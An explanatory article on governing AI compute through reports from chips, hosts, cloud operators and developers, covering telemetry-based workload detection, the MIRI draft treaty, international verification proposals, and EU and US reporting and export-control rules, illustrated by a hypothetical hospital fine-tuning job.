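# Device-level reporting of running software as a way to govern AI compute

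## What a machine can report, and why regulators want to know

Device-level reporting is a proposed way of governing artificial intelligence (AI). Computers that train and run AI systems, or the chips inside them, would regularly report to an authority that they exist, where they are, how heavily they are being used, or which software they are running. This is a form of compute governance, the attempt to steer AI through the computing power, or compute, that it uses. Some laws already attach duties to models whose training exceeded a set amount of computation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, looked at the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking whether the figures were right or whether a company had left out a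 training run. Reports from the machines are one possible way to provide that check.

### Hosts, chips and workloads

A host is a computer, usually a server in a data centre, that runs an operating system and holds one or more AI chips. An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, mostly multiplying and adding large quantities of numbers in parallel. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company NVIDIA sells for data centres. One common design puts eight of them in a server. Fast network links join many servers into a cluster that can work on a single job. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), citing NVIDIA, puts the power draw of an eight-chip server at about 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting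 cooling, storage or the network.

A machine's workload is the job it is running. Training is the workload that makes a model. It feeds the model data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. Inference uses the finished model to produce answers. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a smaller dataset that adapts an existing model to a particular purpose. Training a large model takes far more computation than answering any one question, but inference takes more in total. Sastry and colleagues report that Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90 percent of its workload. AI chips also do work unrelated to AI, such as rendering graphics or simulating physical systems. Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

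### Why regulators look to hardware

An AI model needs data, algorithms and compute, and only compute is physical. Anyone can easily copy a published dataset or piece of code, and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. By contrast, while one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use that capacity, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off.

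Sastry and colleagues base their case on this contrast. Large quantities of chips are detectable, because they fill big buildings and use as much power as a town. They are excludable, because a seller or a cloud company can refuse to supply them. They are also quantifiable, because an official can count chips and look up how many operations per second each one performs. The supply chain is concentrated too. When they wrote, NVIDIA had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands made the lithography machines that TSMC depended on. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in its summary of the same work, puts data-centre AI chips at under 1 percent of all high-end chips in 2022, so a rule about them need not cover games consoles or a university's small cluster.

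The argument is weaker for smaller jobs. A single copy of a finished model runs on modest hardware, and Sastry and colleagues accept that regulating every use of every model is neither feasible nor desirable. Counting hardware also doesn't show what it is running. A satellite photograph may show a data centre, but most large data centres contain general-purpose machines, and even a hall known to contain AI chips could be training a new model, serving an old one or forecasting the weather. A regulator needs information from inside the data centre to find out which.

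### A ladder of disclosures

Reports from inside can be very thin or very rich. The table orders the possible contents roughly from the least revealing to the most.

| What the report contains | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The chip exists | How many AI chips are there, and who acquired them? | Are they still where the records put them? |
| Location | In which country or building is the chip? | Is anyone using it? |
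| Activity | How busy is the chip, and for how long? | What is the work? |
| Kind of workload | Is this training, inference or something other than AI? | Whose model is it, and what is it for? |
| Running programs | Which programs has the host started? | What are those programs doing, and with which data? |
| Training transcript | How did the developer make this model, from which data and with how much compute? | Did the machines also do work that the record omits? |

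A hypothetical example shows what information each step reveals. A hospital wants to fine-tune its language model for drafting discharge letters on the hospital's past letters. It rents one server with eight AI chips from a cloud company for three days.

Reporting that the chips exist is easy. NVIDIA's command-line tool for the host, nvidia-smi, prints the number of GPUs, their product name and a unique identifier for each, according to NVIDIA's manual. For the hospital's server, the report would be eight identifiers and a model name. Sastry and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't involve the machine, a chip registry in which producers, sellers and resellers record every transfer. Neither method shows that a hospital is using the chips.

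Location is harder to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two methods. Inspectors can visit, count the chips and leave cameras to show that none are removed. Or the chip can answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay sets a maximum distance between them. The chip would sign its answers with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. A successful check could place the eight chips in a data centre near Dublin while the hospital is in Lisbon. Customers use rented chips over the internet, so a chip's location doesn't show where its user is. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists verifying chip location and verifying workloads as separate unsolved problems.

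The next level of reporting is how busy the chips are. The "GPU utilization" figure that nvidia-smi displays is easy to misread because it measures only time. A user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *GPU utilization*, quotes the company's definition: the percentage of the last sampling period, a second or less, in which at least one kernel (a small program on the GPU) was running. A chip that spends the whole period waiting for data from memory can therefore score 100. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) makes the same point about stalled kernels and time lost to synchronization, and distinguishes this figure from the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves.

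The distinction matters once somebody turns activity into a total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's compute as follows:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Suppose each of the hospital's chips peaks at a round 10¹⁵ operations per second and the job achieves 40 percent of that. Over three days, or 259,200 seconds, the eight chips perform about 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the cloud company instead uses the 98 percent that nvidia-smi might well display, its total will be almost two and a half times too high. Both totals are far below the 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. At the 40 percent rate, this server would need about 99 years to reach that threshold. One server's activity therefore matters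 to a regulator mainly as part of a total across many servers.

To tell what kind of work the chips are doing, an analyst has to look at patterns over time. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses telemetry, the readings a machine gives about itself. It samples nine readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory in use and the traffic between chip and host, and gives them to a classifier, a program that sorts workloads into types. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the power draw of fine-tuning with the same equations as large-scale training, but with a slower rhythm and deeper dips towards idle. Its model of inference has no steady rhythm. So the hospital's server would probably show up as training of some sort, but the readings would be much the same whatever the letters said.

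A list of running programs is often less informative than any of this, though it sounds more so. nvidia-smi can list the processes active on each GPU. A help page from San Diego State University shows a real example with two GPUs running different jobs, one using 45 percent of its GPU's cores and the other 64 percent. The tool lists both as "python". Programs written in the Python language run inside another program, called an interpreter, and the list shows the interpreter's name. The hospital's fine-tuning job would very likely appear as "python", and so would a script the billing office uses to merge two spreadsheets.

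Supercomputer centres have struggled for years to identify the software their users run. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) matched the names of program files on US research machines against a list of known applications and could identify only about 39 percent of the computing time. Most of the rest came from machines that did not yet collect the names, but another 15.6 percent had names that matched nothing, and where the name was "python", the analysts could not tell what the program did. Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues point out in *SIREN* (2025) that names are also easy to change. Their own system collects more data, including the packages that a Python program has imported and a "fuzzy hash" of the script, a fingerprint that stays similar when the file changes slightly. They tried it on the European supercomputer LUMI with twelve volunteers,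 whose 13,448 jobs started over 2.3 million processes, or roughly 170 per job. For the hospital, the imported packages would reveal the training, which the bare program name did not. But richer lists also tend to pick up file paths, and a folder called "oncology_letters" reveals more about the customer than a regulator of compute needs to know. Even a bare program list can intrude further than a workload classification and still reveal less about training.

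The training transcript, at the top level, records the data, settings and intermediate weights of a run. An inspector who has one can repeat part of the training and see whether the result matches. In the hospital's case, the transcript includes the patients' letters or something derived from them. It cannot show that nothing else ran on the same machines, so the inspector must check that at the lower level of activity. Scher and Thiergart call the method compute accounting. The data centre verifies what its chips did, then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Eight chips running for three days make 576 chip-hours. If the transcript accounts for 400 of them and the activity log shows the chips were busy throughout, 176 chip-hours remain unexplained.

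### Who reports, and to whom

Any of this information could come from three different reporters, which people can easily confuse when discussing the subject. A device report comes from the chip itself or from a reporting agent, a program installed on the host that collects data and sends it elsewhere. An operator report comes from the company that runs the host, here the cloud company. A developer report comes from whoever is making the model, here the hospital.

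The device can supply readings for every second but has no record of who is paying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers chips that log traces of their own activity for an outside verifier. It rates this option as the most transparent but finds that it has unsolved technical problems, partly because the verifier may not trust the chip's supplier. Part of the answer would be attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software the machine has loaded.

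The cloud company has the customer's name, the bill and the number of hours. Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, judge such billing records very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify. They also note that cloud companies, by design, usually cannot inspect a customer's code and data. So the cloud company can report that the hospital had eight chips for three days, and perhaps that the work resembled training, but only the hospital can report that it involved discharge letters. Similarly, when a developer spreads a training run over several cloud companies, only the developer can report on the whole run. Developers also have the most reason to leave something out.

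Comparing an operator's report with a developer's is a useful check as long as the two are separate firms. Many AI developers run their own data centres, and Heim and colleagues warn that the firm that should be checking is then also the firm under scrutiny. That is a good part of the appeal of device reports, and of measurements that bypass the machine's own software. For example, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests an operator's declaration against the electric current flowing into the GPU.

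What a report has to achieve depends on who receives it. A manufacturer mostly wants to support its product, and for that purpose nvidia-smi can already write an encrypted debug log, which the owner may send to NVIDIA with a bug report. Manufacturers also hold sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have governments compare those records with the clusters that owners have declared. A national regulator can demand documents and punish lies, so it can accept weaker evidence. For example, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total FLOP twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, or to accredited auditors.

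A foreign inspector has no such powers, and may face a government that is helping to cheat. Scher and Thiergart have such a government in mind, and worry that many small or medium-sized sites could jointly train one large model in secret. They think inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres. A national regulator could ignore the hospital's eight chips as far too few to matter, but an inspector looking for a hidden training run would want evidence that they were not part of one. The hospital would have to provide that evidence without giving its patients' letters to another state.

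## Proposals for machines to report what they run

Whether the hospital would have to prove anything depends on which computers a scheme covers. A regulator could monitor every computer, every group of AI chips above a modest size, or only the data centres large enough to train the most capable models. The schemes also differ in who writes the report, and most rely less on the machine itself than the phrase "device reporting" suggests.

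### Every computer

The broadest reporting rule would require laptops, phones and office servers to send an authority a list of their running applications. Few people, if any, seem to propose this. The best-known argument that could support a similar rule is philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", published in 2019, but the devices it describes monitor people rather than software.

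Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. As Futurism's *Big Brother* summarises it, a white ball is a beneficial technology, a grey one does moderate harm and a black one destroys civilization. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but Bostrom expects somebody will if research continues. One of his examples is a discovery that lets an ordinary person destroy a city with materials available everywhere. The discovery couldn't be kept secret for long, because others could make it again. Restricting the materials would come too late. Threats of punishment don't deter people who no longer care what happens to them, and if one person in a million is like that, there are about 8,000 of them in the world.

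Bostrom concludes that two abilities would protect civilization in general: policing that can stop almost any individual before they act, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. A forum page, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, quotes his view that this gives a "pro tanto reason" to strengthen surveillance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh.

The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell describes a proposed "freedom tag", a kind of necklace with cameras pointing in several directions, which each person would wear. The tags would send their recordings to "freedom centers", where AI would monitor them and raise alerts. According to Futurism, the tags would also pick up sound.

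Readers disagree about whether this is a proposal. Futurism presents it as Bostrom's recommendation. Bostrom told Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and only identifies what a general defence would require. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical forum post, takes him to mean that we should consider real-time worldwide surveillance to the extent that the hypothesis is true. The post objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that it isn't clear we must assume technology will keep developing. Bostrom barely discusses the costs of such a system, on the grounds that they are already well known.

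Applied to computers, the argument assumes that anybody can create the danger cheaply and anywhere. That isn't true of AI at present, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips. If that changed, the case for watching ordinary computers would be stronger.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds every year. The smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch would shrink at the same rate, until home computers became dangerous. The treaty's limit is 16 high-end chips, so at that pace it would have to fall below one chip within three years.

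The MIRI researchers doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and call it "certainly not morally desirable" to do so. Instead of monitoring them, their treaty would restrict research into more efficient AI algorithms, so that dangerous training continues to need a lot of hardware. Keeping the reporting duty narrow therefore requires a broad ban on a kind of research that is now legal.

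### Clusters of more than sixteen chips

The treaty aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at every mental task) until it can be done safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would run it. Those two countries would form an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would collect the reports and organise inspections.

The MIRI draft sets one limit on hardware and several on training. It measures hardware in H100-equivalents, after an NVIDIA data-centre chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers, giving the H100 a score of 15,824. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of chips with more computing capacity or memory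 than 16 H100s. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same job. These conditions make it harder for an owner to avoid the rule by splitting up a cluster.

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Further training of models that exist when the treaty takes effect has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP, because many are already public and nobody can recall them.

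If the hospital owned its one eight-chip server and kept it in the basement, the hardware rule would not cover it, though it would cover three such servers in one building. But the hospital rents from a cloud company whose building probably holds far more than 16 chips, so the whole building would be a covered cluster under international monitoring. The hospital's job would still need no approval, because it uses about 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the lower training threshold.

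The limit of 16 is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals would own that many. The MIRI researchers calculate that 16 of them, running at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore carry out a run that ought to be monitored, but a banned run would take about two years. The researchers accept that the limit may have to drop to eight.

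Most of the reporting under this treaty would come from people and governments. Within 120 days, each government would have to gather its covered clusters into declared facilities and send the Technical Body a register listing their locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and network links. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, it would also have to report the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation, which only the developer could supply. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing.

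For checking what the chips do from day to day, the draft lists six possible methods:

- inspectors on the premises
- tamper-proof cameras
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic
- mechanisms built into the chips or added to them later
- the operator's declaration of its workloads
- repeating declared workloads to see whether the results match

Only the built-in mechanisms would have the chip report on itself, and the MIRI researchers don't trust them yet. They think a chip's owner could use weaknesses in current technology to get around remote monitoring, or simply refuse to install the necessary update to the chip's built-in software. Based on an earlier study, they expect secure versions to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access.

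If the Technical Body couldn't establish that a site's chips were doing only permitted work, the site would have to switch them off. An unconvincing report would therefore have the same immediate effect as an incriminating one, which would remove a possible reason for operators to report badly on purpose. But an honest operator could have to switch off its chips because nobody had yet found a reliable way to check its kind of work.

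The MIRI draft sets out an escalating response to suspected violations by a state. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. If there were credible evidence that someone was working towards superintelligence, any member state could, as a last resort, sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb them. Member states could do the same to countries that never signed.

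Consequences that severe call for good evidence, and the evidence is weakest for small clusters. The MIRI researchers think intelligence services could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. To enforce a limit of 16, the coalition would depend mainly on each country's own authorities to find small clusters through sales records, interviews and police work. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore be responsible for finding its own violations. The draft tries to address this by protecting whistleblowers and allowing up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But both the United States and China would have to agree to each inspection, including any on their own territory.

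A year earlier, Aaron Scher and Thiergart had reviewed the technical methods that two rival governments could use to check each other, but did not cover punishment. They would track chips from the factory onwards rather than search for secret data centres. The smaller sites they would still want to monitor might hold about 5,000 chips each, far more than the MIRI limit of 16.

An inspector could check a site's declared chip-hours by repeating some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Inspectors could also infer the kind of work from outside measurements such as power use, though Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a state is trying to disguise its activity. Temporary access to the code might make this more feasible, because inspectors could then record what known workloads look like on the machine being inspected.

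Two other methods would require less trust. One is to slow down the network. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large sets of numbers, while the text a finished model produces is tiny by comparison. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only very slowly with the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, but it would be of little use in a larger training run. Inspectors would need to verify the cabling but would never have to see any code, which makes this one of the options Scher and Thiergart like best.

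The other method is a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or FlexHEG, a secure processor next to the AI chip in a casing that might destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared workload, or control which other chips it may communicate with. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then attach it to existing chips. A FlexHEG would come close to a device report in the full sense, but the report would come from a separate device that both governments had reason to trust. Scher and Thiergart suggest that physical inspections could often substitute for the methods in their review, most of which still need years of research.

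### Only the largest data centres

Other researchers would exempt small clusters. Sastry and colleagues made the best-known case for governing AI through compute, but they didn't originate it. They credit Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to point out the importance of compute, and they take the idea of chips that log their own training work from a 2023 design by Yonadav Shavit. They describe their policies as illustrations and say they disagree significantly among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable.

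They do recommend excluding consumer-scale computing and chips that aren't made for AI. They cite a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, as an example of suitable scope. It covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre, which is about 100,000 H100s, or more than 6,000 times the MIRI limit. The thresholds differ because a national regulator mainly wants to know about companies at the frontier, which can't easily hide a building of that size, while the MIRI researchers are trying to rule out a secret project anywhere in the world.

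Sastry and colleagues discuss four ways for a government to monitor AI compute: public information about who owns large computers, required reports from cloud companies and developers, a register of chips, and "privacy-preserving workload monitoring". *Governing Through the Cloud* gives a detailed plan for the second, in which cloud companies would be the intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Only the fourth could involve a machine reporting what it runs.

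They are wary of device-level reporting. A chip processes a stream of very simple instructions, and it is hard to tell from these what the job is for. The stream may also contain private or commercially valuable information, so a crude monitoring system could be useless to the regulator and, in their words, "potentially disastrous" for the people whose data it exposed. They would begin with what the data centre's operator can already observe. The chip-hours on a customer's bill can be enough to rule out a very large training run. The operator can also see that a cluster serving users constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a cluster used for training usually reads its data from nearby storage.

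Chips could also keep cryptographically protected logs, which the developer would later show to an inspector. With the right technology, the regulator might receive only a single bit indicating whether the computation followed the rules. This would be much less intrusive than a list of running programs and more directly relevant to the law. It would first require translating the law into a test that a machine can apply, which is easy for a limit on FLOP but hard for a rule about what a model is for.

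Sastry and colleagues mostly expect a report to lead to closer examination. A large training run might trigger an outside audit, and after a harmful incident the regulator could work with the cloud company to shut the system down and find out who was responsible. They also discuss chips that could be disabled remotely, but warn that criminals or governments could misuse this ability.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* has the narrowest scope in this group. The working paper, by Mauricio Baker of the RAND Corporation (an American research institute) and four co-authors, concerns jobs that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so neither the hospital nor most universities would have anything to report. It would have an inspector check both that declared work was what the developer claimed and that no undeclared work took place in known or hidden data centres.

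Baker and his co-authors describe six "layers" of evidence for these tasks. The layers are largely independent, so someone who evaded one would still have to evade the others.

1. Security features in the AI chip itself record traces of its activity for confidential analysis.
2. Network taps, which both sides have examined beforehand, intercept the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work.
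3. Sensors such as power meters estimate how much computing took place in total, and a separate trusted cluster repeats parts of the declared work to see whether the declarations add up to that total.
4. Whistleblower programmes give staff a safe way to reveal violations.
5. Inspectors interview the staff.
6. Intelligence agencies collect their own evidence.

Only layer 1 depends on the device's own report, and the last three layers depend on people. Layers 2 and 3 use equipment that the chip's owner and manufacturer don't control, but its measurements still have to be compared with a declaration from the operator or developer. For example, a power meter can show that a building was busy in March, but an inspector can test whether it was running a particular job only after someone claims that it was.

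Baker and colleagues think any one of these layers could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, but none of them is yet. The first three can probably be circumvented until engineers solve a long list of research problems, including how to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design and how to estimate the power a given workload should use. Whistleblowing and interviews could start with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A government that wanted to verify an agreement now would therefore have to rely mostly on human sources, with the machines' reports as a supplement.

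The working paper is also cautious about linking reports to penalties. If a monitoring device could also shut chips down, the paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. An operator's refusal to cooperate could count as a sign of a violation, as it does in nuclear inspections.

### Starting with public clusters

In 2026 the discussion moved from treaty designs towards tools that people could start building. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter called for tools to pace AI development, and researchers at the leading AI companies have increasingly asked for them too. One response is the proposed Open Compute Verification Observatory, a public archive of telemetry from AI chips. Publicly funded computing centres would contribute readings such as power draw, clock speed and temperature, each labelled with the work the chips were doing. Researchers would use the archive to develop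 methods for distinguishing training, inference and other work, and try to defeat those methods.

The main reason to start with public centres is that a public project to train an open model can run jobs at a realistic scale and is free to publish labels for them. AI companies have the scale but are unlikely to disclose what each job was, while independent researchers can label everything but have only a few chips. The proposal suggests beginning in Switzerland, where the open model Apertus was trained on the Alps supercomputer, which has more than 10,000 NVIDIA chips.

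The model for the observatory is a network of volunteers who monitor Galileo, the European satellite navigation system. Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, with little official explanation. Within roughly two months, volunteers had set up their own receivers and were publicly reporting the satellites' behaviour. The proposal acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A navigation satellite has to broadcast its signal to be useful, but telemetry leaves a data centre only if the operator sends it. The operator can also alter a chip's readings or replay old ones, whereas nobody was faking Galileo's signal to fool the volunteers.

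Because participation would be voluntary, the observatory would cover only operators whom nobody suspects. It couldn't catch anyone breaking the rules, and it might do some harm if companies cited their participation as proof that stricter checks were unnecessary. Its value would be in research, because the methods that inspectors might one day use on unwilling operators need testing on large sets of honestly labelled examples, and few of these are public.

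The table compares the schemes, from the widest coverage to the narrowest, with the voluntary observatory at the end.

| Proposal | Coverage | Content of the report | Recipient | Consequence of a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's "freedom tags" (a thought experiment more than a plan) | Every person; no rule for computers | Continuous video and sound | Monitoring centres that use AI | An alert, so that police can intervene before the act |
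| MIRI draft | All clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Chip registers, declared workloads, code and data for larger training runs, on-site measurements | Coalition Technical Body, which passes everything to the US and China | Chips switched off; sanctions; force as a last resort |
| Scher and Thiergart | AI chips, possibly including fairly small data centres | Chip locations, activity registers, memory snapshots or outside measurements | The other governments in an agreement | Left open |
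| Sastry and colleagues | Industrial-scale AI computing | Customers' compute use; perhaps a yes or no on compliance | A regulator | Closer scrutiny, an audit or a shutdown |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Jobs using thousands of chips for months | Chip logs, network data and power readings, checked against declarations | The states in an agreement | Left to the agreement; several parties should approve any enforcement |
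| Open Compute Verification Observatory | Public clusters that volunteer | Labelled chip telemetry | A public research archive | None |

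## What operators and cloud providers must already report

None of those schemes is law. The reporting duties that governments have enacted fall on organisations, namely the developer that trains a model, the company that exports a chip, or the data centre that rents it out. Their staff fill in forms or keep records, and the machines themselves don't send anything to the government.

### Developers report training runs

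Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced a duty to report large training runs in the United States. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planning to, had to keep the federal government informed of its training plans, its protection against theft, who held the finished weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone who acquired a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total computing power.

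The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would tell BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with a list of questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds at the time.

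Under the Defense Production Act, wilfully failing to answer carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Only the prison term would have worried a large developer, since a single training run can cost tens of millions of dollars. No developer faced either penalty, because President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 and BIS did not finalize the proposed rule.

The European Union does have such a duty, and its threshold is ten times lower. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP, or after it learns that the model will. Developers usually know how much computation they have planned, so the two weeks can start before training ends. The developer may argue in the same notification that the model isn't dangerous despite its size. If the developer fails to notify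 the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model as posing systemic risk.

A developer notifies the Commission once per model but must also keep technical documentation that includes the computation used and the known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. This gives developers a much stronger incentive to be truthful than a $10,000 fine does.

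The FLOP total is still the developer's own estimate. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let developers calculate it from chip usage, much as in the FLOP formula for cloud customers, or from the size of the model and its training data. An error of up to 30 percent is acceptable, so a developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

### Renting chips across borders

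The newest American duties concern access to chips, regardless of what the customer does with them. US export controls have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China for years, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule didn't make clear whether a chip in a Malaysian data centre was "for" the Chinese customer who rented it. Older BIS advice, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suggested that it wasn't, on the grounds that a company selling computing capacity doesn't ship anything to the user.

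The Commerce Department first tried to deal with rented chips through American cloud companies. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* describes a January 2024 proposal for know-your-customer checks. American companies that rent out servers, and their foreign resellers, would have had to verify the identity of each foreign customer. They would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. A Malaysian company renting out its own NVIDIA servers would have had no such duty. The proposal was still unfinished when President Trump rescinded the order behind its AI provisions.

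The current rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Because it is an interim final rule, it took effect before the end of the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

Under the BIS rule described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre gives, or will give, certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets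 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the number of embargoed countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

In H100s, the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

News reports round this to 750. It is about 95 servers like the one the hospital rents. With newer chips, fewer are needed to reach the limit. A January 2026 BIS rule on sales to China sets a threshold of 21,000 TPP per chip, and about 570 chips with that score would reach the limit.

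TPP measures what the chips could do, so nobody has to estimate how busy they are. This makes the threshold much easier to apply than one in FLOP, but also cruder. A customer that rents 800 chips and leaves them idle exceeds the limit, while one that runs 700 chips day and night does not. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40 percent utilisation, 750 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so a Chinese company could stay below the American limit and still train a model just short of the EU's threshold for systemic risk in that time. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take it more than ten years. With 8-bit numbers, the same chips could perform up to twice as many operations, but their TPP would be no higher, because TPP gives less weight to operations on shorter numbers.

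Chips in different buildings count together if the buildings are "linked data centers", meaning that they share computing resources or workloads. For example, 400 H100s in Singapore and 400 in Malaysia would count together if they served the same job. Access through an intermediary also counts. It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. National Law Review describes the limit as access for "a company", while The Vanguard USA refers to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 chips each would exceed the limit only if BIS adds their chips together.

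The duty also continues after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit, its owner or operator must obtain a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. The supplier must warn the buyer of this in advance.

### Who has to know the customer

Under US export law, a supplier's obligations depend on what it knows, which includes being aware that something is highly probable. A company can't protect itself by deliberately not asking. To show that it had no knowledge of a prohibited use, a supplier is expected to keep records of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether companies from Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly own or control those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping.

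This is mainly a duty to keep records, and the information passes through several companies. If the hospital's cloud company wants more American chips for its building near Dublin, it will probably ask the hospital who owns it. The answer goes into the cloud company's file, and a record of the check goes to the supplier. BIS may never see either unless it investigates or the supplier applies for a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on sales to China, similarly requires checks on the buyer's customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

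One exclusion depends on the workload. A data centre needs no licence for computing that a customer uses exclusively for a commercial recommender system, software that suggests products in an online shop or posts on a social network. The company relying on this exclusion has to file a notice with BIS, but the notice doesn't prove that the chips ran nothing else. To check that, BIS would have to determine what the chips were running, which the rest of the rule doesn't require.

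Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Vanguard USA reports that those that don't may face restrictions on future exports. WilmerHale describes a separate 30-day grace period for shipments that were already on their way.

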